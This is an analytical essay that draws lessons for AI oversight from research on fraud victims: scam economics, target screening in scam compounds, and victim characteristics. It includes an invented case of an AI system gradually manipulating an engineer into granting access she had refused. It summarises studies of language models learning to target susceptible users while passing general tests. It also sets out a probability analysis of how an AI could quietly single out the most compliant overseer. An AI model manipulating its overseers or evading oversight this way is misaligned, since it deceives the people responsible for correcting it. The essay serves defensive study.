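# Lessons from fraud victimization research for resisting manipulation by AI systems

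## Fraud research and the problem of overseeing AI systems

Fraud is deliberate deception that gets a person to hand over money, information or access. Psychologists, criminologists and consumer agencies have studied for decades how it works and who falls for it, and their work is the largest body of evidence on how people come to trust a deceiver over weeks, months or years. Organisations that run capable AI systems appoint people to check what those systems do, and a system might one day mislead those people gradually, over many conversations. Fraud research offers some guidance on how that could happen and what might prevent it, although fraudsters and AI systems differ in ways that limit the comparison.

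On October 31, 2023, the personal finance columnist Charlotte Cowles took a call that appeared to come from Amazon. The caller asked about $8,000 of MacBooks and iPads ordered through a business account, as Deseret News recounts, but Cowles had no such account. The agent passed her to a man who claimed to work for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He told her that her name had come up in money laundering and drug trafficking cases and that there were warrants for her arrest in two states. A supposed CIA investigator then took over and told her to speak to no one and to withdraw $50,000 of her $80,000 in savings for safekeeping. The callers knew her date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number. That evening, as Cowles (2024) wrote in *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box*, she taped the cash into a shoe box and carried it down to the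 street, where a white Mercedes pulled up to collect it. The calls had lasted about five hours. Cowles told Tuchman (2024), in *Financial advice columnist shares warning about phone scams*, that it happened "very gradually, incrementally"; a request for the cash at the start of the first call would presumably have failed.

In a slower, invented case with no criminal, an engineer at a hospital group reviews the changes that an AI system proposes to the group's scheduling software. In the first week, the system asks for permission to edit its own access rights in order to fix a fault, and she refuses. Over the next two months it asks for smaller things, such as a shorter test or a temporary password, each with a sensible explanation. The fixes work. The system also reports one of its own mistakes before she notices it, and she begins to read its explanations less closely. In the third month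 it asks to keep one of the temporary passwords and points out that she has already renewed it six times. In the fifth month it proposes a change, labeled as routine tidying, that includes the permission she refused in the first week. She approves it in under a minute. She would probably have stopped it if a colleague had shown her all five months of requests on one page, but each request looked harmless on the day it arrived.

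### Terms

Researchers use *fraud* and *scam* interchangeably, for both quick tricks and long deceptions. A *confidence game* is a fraud that first wins the target's trust and then exploits it. Most of the frauds that matter for the engineer's case are confidence games.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines *investment fraud* as inducing investors to buy on the basis of false information, usually with a promise of large returns at little risk. In a *romance scam*, the fraudster feigns a romantic relationship to obtain money. The FBI's category of confidence/romance fraud is wider and includes feigned friendships and family ties, such as when a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble. A *romance-baiting scam* combines a romance scam with investment fraud. The fraudster builds a relationship over weeks or months and then steers the target into a fake investment. *Fake it till you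 make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) describes this combination under its better-known name, "pig butchering", a term that scammers use and many researchers avoid. According to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026), a Justice Department statement, the fake platform displays large profits until the victim runs out of money or discovers the fraud, and then the scammers break off contact.

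An *overseer* is a person whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. It is broader than fraud because it does not require a plan to steal anything, or even an outright lie. *Gradual manipulation* spreads over many interactions, each of which looks harmless alone. Influence can be gradual without being manipulative. If the system had spent five months showing the engineer sound evidence that wider access was safe, and that evidence had changed her mind, that would have been ordinary persuasion.

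### Belief and action

Hanoch, Wood, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a research review, that a fraud has to get its target to do two separate things: believe a story and then act on it. Cowles had to believe that she was under investigation and also go to the bank. Someone might believe such a story and still call a lawyer first, or doubt it and pay anyway.

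Most laboratory research on lying deals only with belief. Participants try to tell true statements from false ones, and they do rather badly. Fraud also involves a decision, so fraud researchers need two more terms. *Compliance* means doing what the deceiver asks, such as paying, disclosing or approving. *Susceptibility* is how likely a person is to go along with a fraudulent approach. It differs from actual loss, since a highly susceptible person loses nothing if no fraudster ever contacts them.

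A defence against fraud can target either belief or action. Teaching people to recognise scams targets belief, but a bank can delay a suspicious transfer even when the customer is wholly convinced. Similarly, training might have made the engineer more suspicious of the request in the fifth month. A rule requiring a second person to approve any change to access rights might have stopped the change without altering her beliefs.

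Fraud also requires the victim's cooperation, which sets it apart from burglary and makes it hard to study. Victims can take months to realise that a crime has occurred, and some refuse to accept it even when police, relatives and their bank show them the evidence. Surveys that ask people whether they have been defrauded will miss these victims.

### Five kinds of evidence

Hanoch and colleagues describe psychological research on fraud as only just emerging, and the existing research draws on sources that cover quite different parts of the problem.

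Most headline figures on fraud losses come from complaints to authorities. The FBI puts losses to online fraud in 2025 at $17.7 billion, including $8.6 billion from investment fraud and $929 million from confidence/romance fraud. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gives losses of $15.9 billion for the same year from 3 million reports, with about half lost to investment scams. The FBI's complaint center contributes to the FTC's database, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice. The FBI also files each complaint under a single crime type, so a romance-baiting scam counts as either romance fraud or investment fraud. The romance figure is therefore a poor guide to how often scammers used a feigned relationship to draw victims in.

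A more serious weakness is that few victims complain. Close to 90% never report, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, a summary of the Hanoch review. Some do not know whom to tell, some distrust the police, and many feel embarrassed. The exact share depends on the question asked. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Statistics Netherlands' *More victims of online crime in 2024* gives a much higher figure of 48%, but it covers hacking and threats as well as fraud, and counts reports to any "agency or person". Only 18% of victims had notified the police.

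Victims who report fraud are unlikely to be typical, since people who lose a lot have more reason to report it. Estimates of total losses therefore depend heavily on assumptions about the majority who don't. *From pyramid to iceberg* (2025), by the Dutch financial regulator AFM, estimates losses from investment fraud in the Netherlands at €750 million a year, ten times the €75 million in police figures for 2024. In the United States, the FTC says that the cost of fraud in 2024 "could be as high as" $195.9 billion, while consumers reported a little over $12 billion. The FTC figure is an upper bound, but Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE, repeats it as the agency's estimate of real losses. FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors* gives the agency's range for older adults alone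 as $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, which shows how uncertain these estimates are.

Population surveys question a sample of the public instead of relying on complaints, so they find many victims who never went to the police. The UK government's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029* uses one such survey for its estimate of more than 4 million fraud offences in England and Wales in the year to September 2025. That was 45% of all the crime in the survey, and about 1 adult in 14 was a victim. Surveys still depend on respondents who know that someone defrauded them and will admit it to an interviewer, and studies that leave out people with dementia probably miss some of the worst-affected victims. Surveys also miss anyone who is in the middle of a long fraud and still believes in it. This limits the comparison with gradual manipulation, because the engineer in the fifth month would have told any interviewer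 that nothing was wrong.

Investigators sometimes seize fraudsters' own records. A mailing list that records each person's payments includes victims who never complained and victims who never found out. But it covers only operations that the police caught, and it shows who paid better than it shows why. Leaked conversations can fill some of that gap. The investigation in Fortune followed Simon, a widower who lost $800,000 within months to a fictitious woman he had met online. Using leaked documents, the reporters traced the theft to a scam compound in Myanmar and showed him hundreds of pages of his own conversations. Researchers seldom get such logs, which record the deception as it happened, unaltered by hindsight.

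Interviews give the fullest account of what a victim thought at each stage. The same reporters spoke to 58 Americans who had lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million each. The group included doctors, IT professionals and academics, which is good evidence that expertise does not make a person immune. The interviews cannot show whether doctors fall for scams more or less often than other people, because the reporters spoke only to people who had lost money. People who agree to an interview have also accepted that they were victims, and they tell the story knowing how it ended. Cowles's essay has the same strengths and limits.

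In experiments, researchers show volunteers a mock scam, such as a letter announcing a sweepstakes prize, and ask how willing they would be to respond. Other studies mix real and fake websites and ask which are which. Everyone sees the same material, so differences between groups cannot arise from the fraudsters' choice of whom to approach, as they can in all the other data. But the experiments are less realistic, because volunteers stand to lose nothing, often only say what they would do, and typically see just a message or two in a single sitting. No ethics committee would let a researcher spend six months gaining a volunteer's trust and then take their savings. In a commentary reported by the Association for Psychological Science, Jacob Stanley and David Smith of Temple University argue that researchers need to study scams in real time, because "vulnerability unfolds over time". This is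 probably the worst gap in the evidence for anyone interested in slow deception, since the method with the best controls is the least suited to studying it.

The choice among these sources can reverse a finding. According to the FTC, older Americans report losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger ones, which suggests that age protects people. But in records from mail-fraud operations, victims' odds of responding to another scam rose with age, which suggests the opposite. Both results may be right about the people they cover. The FTC says older adults may be better at avoiding losses, or may be more willing to report scam attempts that failed.

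### Why overseers might be targets

Some fraudsters already target people for their authority rather than their savings. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over a company's email account or other communication channel, often by tricking someone, and uses it to trigger an unauthorised payment. The FBI received 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.0 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The average across all complaints it received was $20,699. Any employee who can release someone else's funds can be a target, even one who isn't rich, gullible or lonely.

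An overseer has the same kind of power, and can grant access, waive a test, or let a system keep running. If an AI system came to pursue something its overseers would refuse, persuading one of them might be easier than getting around the technical barriers. Even without a criminal's motives, a system could learn which explanations tend to get a request approved, whether or not the request deserves it, because developers train AI systems partly on human approval. A person with access to the system could also instruct it to mislead.

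An overseer's working conditions would help a manipulative AI system. A romance scammer has to find a target, start a conversation and keep it going for weeks, whereas an overseer's job puts them in contact with the system every working day. But overseers also have protections that Cowles lacked on the telephone, such as colleagues within reach, written rules and a log of every exchange. The case for applying findings about victims to overseers therefore has to be made separately for each finding.

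Before an organisation can draw on this research, it needs to know how fraudsters choose their targets and whether education and expertise protect anyone. It also needs to know which tactics lead a person from a small favour to a ruinous one, how long that takes, and why victims stay once the warning signs are plain. Experiments on manipulation by AI systems can then show where these systems resemble fraudsters and where they differ. The remaining questions about defence are whether the effects of training last, whether the benefits of moving overseers between posts outweigh the loss of their experience, and whether anyone can detect a drift made up of individually harmless steps without flagging every honest request.

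## How fraudsters choose their targets

Fraudsters who plan to spend weeks on one person usually can't tell in advance who is worth the time. In most long frauds, they choose their targets in stages. They contact many people, question those who reply, drop the ones who look unprofitable and concentrate on the rest. By the time someone loses money, they have passed several rounds of selection without noticing.

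### Screening in scam compounds

The most detailed account of how fraudsters choose their targets comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had worked at the lowest level, most of them as victims of trafficking, and 30 had held higher posts such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. They said that in romance-baiting scams, low-level workers make contact, filter the replies and build trust over weeks or months, then hand the target to a senior specialist who extracts the money.

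The first message is vague and easy to send, such as a text apparently sent to the wrong number or a friendly comment on social media. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams based on Reddit data, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that begin by trying to get a reply.

Fraudsters start asking questions once someone replies. A Malaysian held in a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, told the interviewers that workers had to obtain "key information" in the first few conversations: the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The questions would have sounded like small talk to the target, but the team used the answers to decide whether to continue.

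The teams looked for people who had money and seemed open to manipulation, which they judged from signs such as loneliness, eagerness for connection, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. They dropped people who had little money, seldom replied, kept raising doubts or didn't develop a rapport with them. Someone could therefore escape the scam without recognising it, just by being slow to answer messages.

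In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on contacting people and building trust. The other 13% handled the final extraction of money, management, money laundering and technical systems. Gressel and colleagues derived these figures from insiders' accounts and from staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. Other divisions may be organised differently, but the figures suggest that conversation takes most of the labour in such a scam, which would explain why the teams are so quick to drop people. The interviews can't show how accurate this screening is, because nobody knows how many of the dropped people would have paid.

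Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, observed the same screening from the target's side. They set up social media accounts for 37 invented people and had a language model write the replies under human supervision. In seven weeks, 4,725 scam accounts contacted these decoys, which held conversations with 568 of them. In an earlier trial, a scammer posing as a Ukrainian beautician asked "Jason", a fictitious software engineer, about his age, job and routine within the first five days. When Jason later mentioned his bedtime, the scammer claimed to keep almost the same hours. Cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts typically came up only after 70 or more messages.

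The scammers also checked for time-wasters. They asked for a selfie in 20% of conversations, and some used "alaye", a code word Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another. One complained, in Nigerian Pidgin, that wasting time on this target cost money.

### Why some scams look implausible

Fraudsters can also filter people before the first reply. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, examines why emails promising a share of an African fortune so often mention Nigeria, when many people associate the country with exactly this fraud. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Scammers invent the rest of the story, so they could easily claim to be somewhere else.

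Herley's answer depends on costs. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes work. Some of the people who reply are *viable*, meaning that they will eventually pay. The others will lose interest or see through the story, and the scammer can't be sure in advance who is who. Herley describes the problem with these quantities:

- *N* is the number of people the scammer could pursue, and *d* is the share of them who are viable.
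- *G* is the net gain from a viable person, and *C* is the cost of pursuing someone who never pays.
- *tp*, the true positive rate, is the share of viable people whom the scammer pursues.
- *fp*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-viable people whom the scammer pursues.

The expected profit is then

*N* × [*d* × *tp* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *fp* × *C*].

A scammer who pursues everyone has *tp* = *fp* = 1, and makes money only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If the gain is nine times the cost, at least one person in ten has to be viable for the scammer to break even.

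Suppose a scammer has 10,000 potential targets, and each fruitless correspondence costs $10 while each successful one brings in $90. The dollar amounts are invented, but the rates below come from Herley's example, in which the scammer can rank people by how promising they look and a viable person outranks a non-viable one 90% of the time.

| | 10% are viable | 1% are viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 1,000 | 100 |
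| Profit from pursuing everyone | $0 | −$90,000 |
| Best true positive rate | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Best false positive rate | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Viable people pursued | 818 | 34 |
| Non-viable people pursued | 1,638 | about 129 |
| Profit from pursuing the best prospects | $57,240 | about $1,770 |

When viable people become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24. In the second column, the scammer leaves 66 of the 100 viable people alone because reaching them would mean too many wasted conversations with everyone else. The best cut-off is where pursuing the next, slightly less promising group would cost as much as it brings in. At that point, each extra percentage point on the false positive rate adds (1 − *d*)/*d* × *C*/*G* percentage points to the true positive rate. That ratio is 1 in the first column and 11 in the second, so the scammer has to be choosier when viable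 people are rarer.

On this account, the absurd email screens out people who are unlikely to pay. A more believable email would bring more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but it would also attract many who would write back for a week and then consult a relative or a search engine. Those people laugh at an absurd email and don't reply, so the fraudster spends no time or effort on them.

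Herley derives this explanation from the economics and does not test it against scammers' accounts or compare the profits of absurd and believable emails. Some scammers may instead have copied letters that had worked for others. Romance-baiting scams open with believable messages, which is consistent with Herley's calculation because a victim can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars and labor is cheap. A compound can therefore afford far more fruitless conversations and filter its targets by asking questions.

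Herley also suggests adding fake targets as a defence, so that the share of viable ones falls. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, extend this idea to a whole conversation. In their mathematical model, the scammer revises an estimate after each message of whether the other party is a real victim or a decoy, and then presses on, probes or leaves. A scammer who mistakes a decoy for a victim wastes time and may also lose a payment account, because a decoy who obtains the account details can report it and have it shut down. In their simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys are common enough.

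### When conversation costs almost nothing

If pursuing someone costs nothing, Herley's break-even share falls to zero. Even one viable target then makes the scam worthwhile, and the scammer has no financial reason to drop anyone. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that language models would have roughly this effect, because the labour of persuasion limits scams more than the number of replies does. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), they add that far more people would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than for a story about the king of Nigeria.

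In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) asked ten language models to play a seller who offers free garden furniture but wants a $70 delivery fee in advance. The same model also played the buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each. At that price, a scammer who collects $70 from each victim breaks even if about one person in 4,700 pays. If a human worker's time cost $5 per conversation, one in 14 would have to pay. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up accounts or moving the money.

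Automating scam conversations would hurt the people whom screening now protects. A compound worker drops a persistent doubter to spend the time on other targets, but a program can answer doubts for as long as the target raises them. In Squire's simulations, wary buyers who wanted proof of the seller's identity paid in 21% of the conversations that went ahead, compared with 87% to 92% for three less guarded types. Several of the models won over wary buyers by inventing a name or a phone number. These payment rates are weak evidence of how human buyers would behave, but the simulations show that some models will keep working on a reluctant target.

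By 2025 the compounds had only partly automated their work. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft replies. They also said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to the models. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, similarly judged that some attacks tailored to individual users were still too expensive to run widely, but would become more attractive as prices fell. Effectiveness also matters, and in a seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues an AI agent got more people to comply than human partners did. Insiders said the final extraction of money was too critical to automate, and Gressel and colleagues expect human specialists to keep doing it, so fraudsters would probably still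 be somewhat selective about their targets at that stage.

### AI systems that single out susceptible people

An AI system can also become selective for reasons unrelated to how much effort a conversation takes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit such as gambling or drug use. Most rated sound advice highly, but a "gameable" minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the model towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones.

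Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them without being told to, and encouraged their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment, it identified them from a background note on the user's character, for instance that the person was easily convinced. It learned the harmful behaviour even faster when the cue was arbitrary, with gameable users liking red and the others liking blue.

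In another variant, both groups started with identical information, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. This sorting was crude, and half the users in this variant were gameable, which reduces the penalty for guessing wrong. Still, it is similar to how compound workers use their early questions.

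Here, bad ratings made the model selective about whom it targeted, as labour costs do for a scammer. Encouraging a user who would object lowered the model's score, so training favoured caution with such users. This selectivity also hid the behaviour from general tests. The version trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

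The users were simulated, and the model was far weaker than current ones. Williams and colleagues also point out that an AI system usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers during training, so it can't single out an individual rater. Overseers are more exposed because they deal with the same system repeatedly. If the system in the hospital example kept a record of its requests, it would have data on how quickly the engineer approved each one and which explanations had satisfied her, without needing to ask about her hobbies.

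Later work tested newer models, but it studied the effect of instructions rather than training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told 15 models to steer customers towards an option they would not have recommended on their own. Each customer either mentioned a vulnerability, such as money being extremely tight, or said the opposite, such as money not being an issue. Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or money trouble to persuade them. Among the nine open-source models, the instruction increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who were not. The difference was 6.7 points for anxious customers.

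The models' targeting differed somewhat from that of the compounds. Compound workers look for lonely people, but having nobody to talk to made no difference to how the models treated customers. Customers who admitted to knowing little faced slightly less exploitation than those who claimed some knowledge. Newer models also differed from one another. The newest Gemini model targeted distress and money trouble at least about twice as strongly as the open-source average, while GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol showed no such targeting. Developers can apparently prevent the behaviour, at least in single replies to invented customers. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether real customers would follow the advice.

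### What selection means for a team of overseers

Suppose that an AI system needs the approval of any one overseer, and that each overseer has a chance *p* of complying with a deceptive request. All *n* of them refuse with a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one complies with a chance of

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of ten overseers independently has a 16.4% chance of approving a manipulative request, a rate borrowed from a mock-scam study, the chance that at least one approves is about 83%. If each has a 5% chance, it is still about 40%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate for overseers and a mock scam differs from a request for access rights. The calculation also changes if the organisation requires two approvals.

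The formula assumes that the overseers' decisions are independent, which is unlikely in practice. Ten people with the same training may all accept the same false explanation or all reject it. If they always reacted alike, the chance of at least one approval would stay at 16.4% for a team of any size, but a successful deception would fool every member. Colleagues can also warn each other, so one person's refusal can make the next person more careful.

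The formula also assumes that the system approaches everyone. At *p* = 16.4%, trying all ten overseers would produce more than eight refusals on average, and anyone who refused might report the attempt. Herley treats the risk of arrest as negligible for online scammers, who can move on to the next name. An AI system inside an organisation has only a few overseers to choose from, and one report could lead to its shutdown. A system that pursued a forbidden goal would therefore have good reason to be selective, and Williams and colleagues' results suggest that training could make it selective without any deliberate plan.

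Differences within the team then matter more than its average. Suppose nine overseers each have a 1% chance of complying and the tenth has a 50% chance, for an average of 5.9%. A system that approached all ten would succeed about 54% of the time, but one that had identified the tenth overseer would succeed 50% of the time with a single request, and the other nine would see nothing to report.

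## Who gets deceived

If an organisation knew which of the people overseeing its AI systems would approve a deceptive request, it could move them to other work. Fraud researchers have spent decades looking for characteristics that set victims apart, but few hold up from one study to the next. Studies disagree partly because some measure whether people recognise a scam, while others measure whether they reply to one, lose money once or lose it repeatedly. A characteristic can affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others.

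### A mock scam with 644 older adults

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues staged a scam themselves instead of relying on victims' own reports. In late 2021 they posed as the US Retirement Protection Task Force, a fictitious government agency, and approached 644 people in the Chicago area. All belonged to a long-running study of ageing, so the researchers already had measurements of their memory, mood and financial knowledge. The researchers did not tell participants about the experiment beforehand.

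Each person received two letters warning of unusual activity on a file that affected their Social Security and Medicare benefits, the US public pension and health insurance for older people. The 223 people with a working email address received the same warning by email. A live agent tried to phone everyone twice to ask whether the activity was legitimate and collect personal information.

The agent spoke to 203 people, 17 of whom had rung the number in the letter themselves. Of the 203, 97 were sceptical and gave nothing away, and the other 106 complied. Yu and colleagues defined compliance broadly to include talking to the agent without scepticism and confirming that they had not changed their account, so some of these conversations were fairly harmless. But about 12% of all participants gave away personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

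| | Never reached | Sceptical | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Share of all 644 | 68.5% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Average age | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Average years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Share with dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Financial literacy questions answered correctly | 74.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Unawareness of scams (1 to 7, higher is less aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |

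The compliance rate was 16.4% among all participants, but 52% among those who spoke to the agent. Most participants were safe because they didn't pick up the phone, which Yu and colleagues call by far the best strategy against fraud. People who oversee an AI system can't use this strategy, because their job is to answer the system's requests.

The people who complied knew less about money and scams than the sceptics. When Yu and colleagues left out the 82 participants with dementia, only the difference in scam awareness remained statistically significant. The three groups did not differ reliably in age, education, income, loneliness, trust in other people or aversion to risk. People who had reported being defrauded before were as likely to comply as those who had not.

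The participants were 86 on average and about one in eight had dementia, so their compliance rate doesn't show how often working-age specialists would comply. Specialists would presumably notice something odd sooner. But the agent put no pressure on anyone and had only a call or two to win their trust, whereas an overseer may have watched an AI system do good work for months. Comparisons within the group are more useful. Participants had 16 years of schooling on average, and those who complied had as much education as those who saw through the call.

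### Age, and the difference between frequency and loss

*Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) analyses mail-fraud records that show more risk at older ages, which seems to contradict surveys. The records cover 1.33 million Americans who paid money to mail scams over 20 years. Compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again, and those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely.

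The seized records and the surveys conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the records had already paid at least once, so the records show who pays again, while surveys mostly measure whether someone has lost money at all. Older people could be harder to deceive the first time and more likely to keep paying once deceived. The 9% increase is also small for a gap of two or three decades.

Differences in exposure also complicate the surveys. For *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood*, Whitty (2019) surveyed 11,780 British adults who had come across an online scam, including 1,057 who had lost money to one. Younger people spent far more time messaging, posting and streaming, which gives fraudsters more chances to reach them. Once Whitty adjusted for these habits and for personality, the odds of having been a victim rose by about 2% with each year of age. At that rate, a 60-year-old's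 odds would be over 40% higher than those of a 40-year-old who behaved the same way online.

Other studies find no effect of age in either direction. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older people are over-represented among victims of online fraud. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) tested responses to mock COVID-19 scams. All age groups were equally willing to respond, although older participants rated the offers as riskier and less beneficial. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 823 people aged 60 or over at addresses from which someone had posted money to scammers. People in their 70s and 80s reported no more frauds in the past year than people in their 60s.

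That survey also shows how much self-reports can undercount fraud. Postal inspectors had intercepted payments from all of these households, yet more than a third of the respondents reported no fraud in the past year. Some of them may not have been the person in the household who paid.

Young adults who report fraud are more likely than older people to have lost money (44% compared with 24%), but the oldest victims typically lose more, according to FTC figures cited in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*. The median loss was $1,450 for people aged 80 and over and about $450 to $500 for those aged 20 to 59. Older people generally have more savings to lose, and *AGING AND MASS MARKETING FRAUD* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) suggests that they may also lose more because they pay repeatedly.

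Even within a single type of victim, being deceived more often doesn't always mean losing more. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* distinguishes chronic victims, who repeatedly lose small sums, from people who lose a great deal in one or a few frauds. The loss from deceiving an overseer would depend mainly on what the overseer can approve. Someone who is hard to deceive but can change access rights for a whole hospital group may pose a greater risk than a credulous colleague who can only approve changes to the staff calendar.

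### Education, income and financial knowledge

In Whitty's survey, better-educated people were more likely to be victims. Each step up a scale of qualifications, such as from school exams to a degree, multiplied the odds by 1.26. The figure fell to 1.18 once Whitty allowed for online habits, so part of educated people's greater risk came from doing more online. The rest might reflect habits that the survey didn't cover, or a greater willingness to recognise and admit a fraud.

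*The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* cites conflicting evidence on whether educated people are harder to deceive. In two experiments, more educated participants were less willing to reply to mock solicitations, but in another, less educated people were better at detecting phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to obtain information. In a Dutch survey of nearly 3,000 people, those with more education were more exposed to investment fraud, phishing and several other kinds of fraud. A study that doesn't separate exposure from deception can make educated people look gullible when fraudsters only contact them more often.

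The evidence on income is similarly mixed. In British official figures from 2016, people in households earning at least £50,000 were almost twice as likely to report fraud as those in households earning under £10,000. Another survey in the same review found the same rate, 17%, at the top and bottom of the income scale. Both groups could plausibly be at higher risk, because fraudsters prefer people with money, while people without it have more reason to hope that an offer is real. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues found that respondents who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more frauds than those who could, though some of them may have been short of money because scammers had taken it.

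Financial literacy, meaning a working knowledge of topics such as interest and investment risk, has somewhat better support. It distinguished the sceptics in the mock scam by Yu and colleagues, at least until the team excluded people with dementia. In two analyses of the same Chinese household survey, the result depended on the outcome measured. One found that financially literate people were better at detecting fraud. The other looked at who had fallen victim and found a U-shaped pattern, with the highest risk among those who knew very little and those who knew a lot.

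### Personality, loneliness and cognitive decline

Whitty also measured several kinds of impulsiveness. One was *urgency*, the tendency to act rashly under strong emotion. People who scored ten points higher on urgency, on a scale from 12 to 48, had more than 50% higher odds of being victims. People who liked excitement or were prone to addiction also had higher odds. But people who thought carefully before acting were slightly more likely to be victims, as were those who felt in control of what happened to them. Whitty suggests that such people may not notice when someone else is directing their decisions.

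*Who can spot an online romance scam?* found that, surprisingly, highly impulsive people were better at telling fraudulent dating profiles from real ones, as were people who took longer to answer. Impulsiveness may harm people later, when a fraudster rushes them for money, rather than when they have time to judge a profile. This is a guess, but it fits the distinction between believing a story and acting on it.

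The evidence on risk-taking is also mixed. Among the known mail-fraud victims, people reported 14% more frauds for each step up a five-point scale of willingness to take financial risks, and those who bought lottery tickets or scratch cards also reported more. Yu and colleagues found no such link, perhaps because their fake agency threatened people with a loss instead of offering them a prize, so gamblers had no particular reason to give it part of their Social Security number.

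DeLiema, Gao and colleagues found that respondents reported 46% more frauds for each additional point on a three-point loneliness scale. They expected social contact to protect people, but respondents who lived with others, saw friends and family often or asked people they trusted for financial advice reported just as many frauds as those who didn't. In one version of the analysis, those who sought advice reported more. This may be because scammers tell victims to keep the offer secret, or because victims first hear about it from a friend who has already joined. Loneliness could also be a result of fraud, since a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

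Cognitive decline is the most plausible risk factor for fraud among older people, but the evidence is still incomplete. Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, surveyed 151 older Canadians, 51 of whom said they had been victims. The victims rated their own language, memory and attention lower than non-victims rated theirs. They were no more trusting, which counts against the common view that victims are gullible. But the victims rated their abilities after the fraud, and discovering that they had been fooled could easily have lowered their opinion of their memory.

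*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* measured vulnerability more directly, by sending simulated phishing emails to participants who did not expect them. It links greater vulnerability to a combination of older age, lower cognition and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. More than 60% of the studies that Shang and colleagues reviewed listed cognitive decline as a cause of vulnerability, but the review found no consensus on how it makes people vulnerable. Few working-age overseers of AI systems will have dementia, but if the cause is reduced attention, a healthy person may have some of the same difficulty for a few hours at the end of a long shift.

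### Investment fraud and romance scams

Some of these contradictions arise because studies combine victims of different frauds. Whitty's study of more than 1,000 victims, cited in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, found that men were more likely to be victims of investment scams and women of consumer scams, such as paying for goods that never arrive. The investment victims were also older than other victims and more convinced that they controlled events. *Romance Scams* cites earlier research that profiles victims of romance fraud as middle-aged, well-educated women with impulsive and addictive tendencies. Whitty and a colleague also found that people who idealise romantic partners were more likely to be victims.

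If these profiles are right, a study that combines both groups could find that sex makes no difference even though it matters in each type of fraud. The same could happen with age. According to the Better Business Bureau, employment scams pose the greatest risk to people under 45, while investment and cryptocurrency scams pose the greatest risk to people over 45.

The victim profiles are not very consistent. In the Dutch survey, men were more likely than women to report dating fraud, but a review of romance scams found women at greater risk. *The Scams Among Us* notes that researchers know even less about the effect of scam type than about the effects of demographics and personality. Romance-baiting scams are also hard to categorize because they combine romance and investment fraud.

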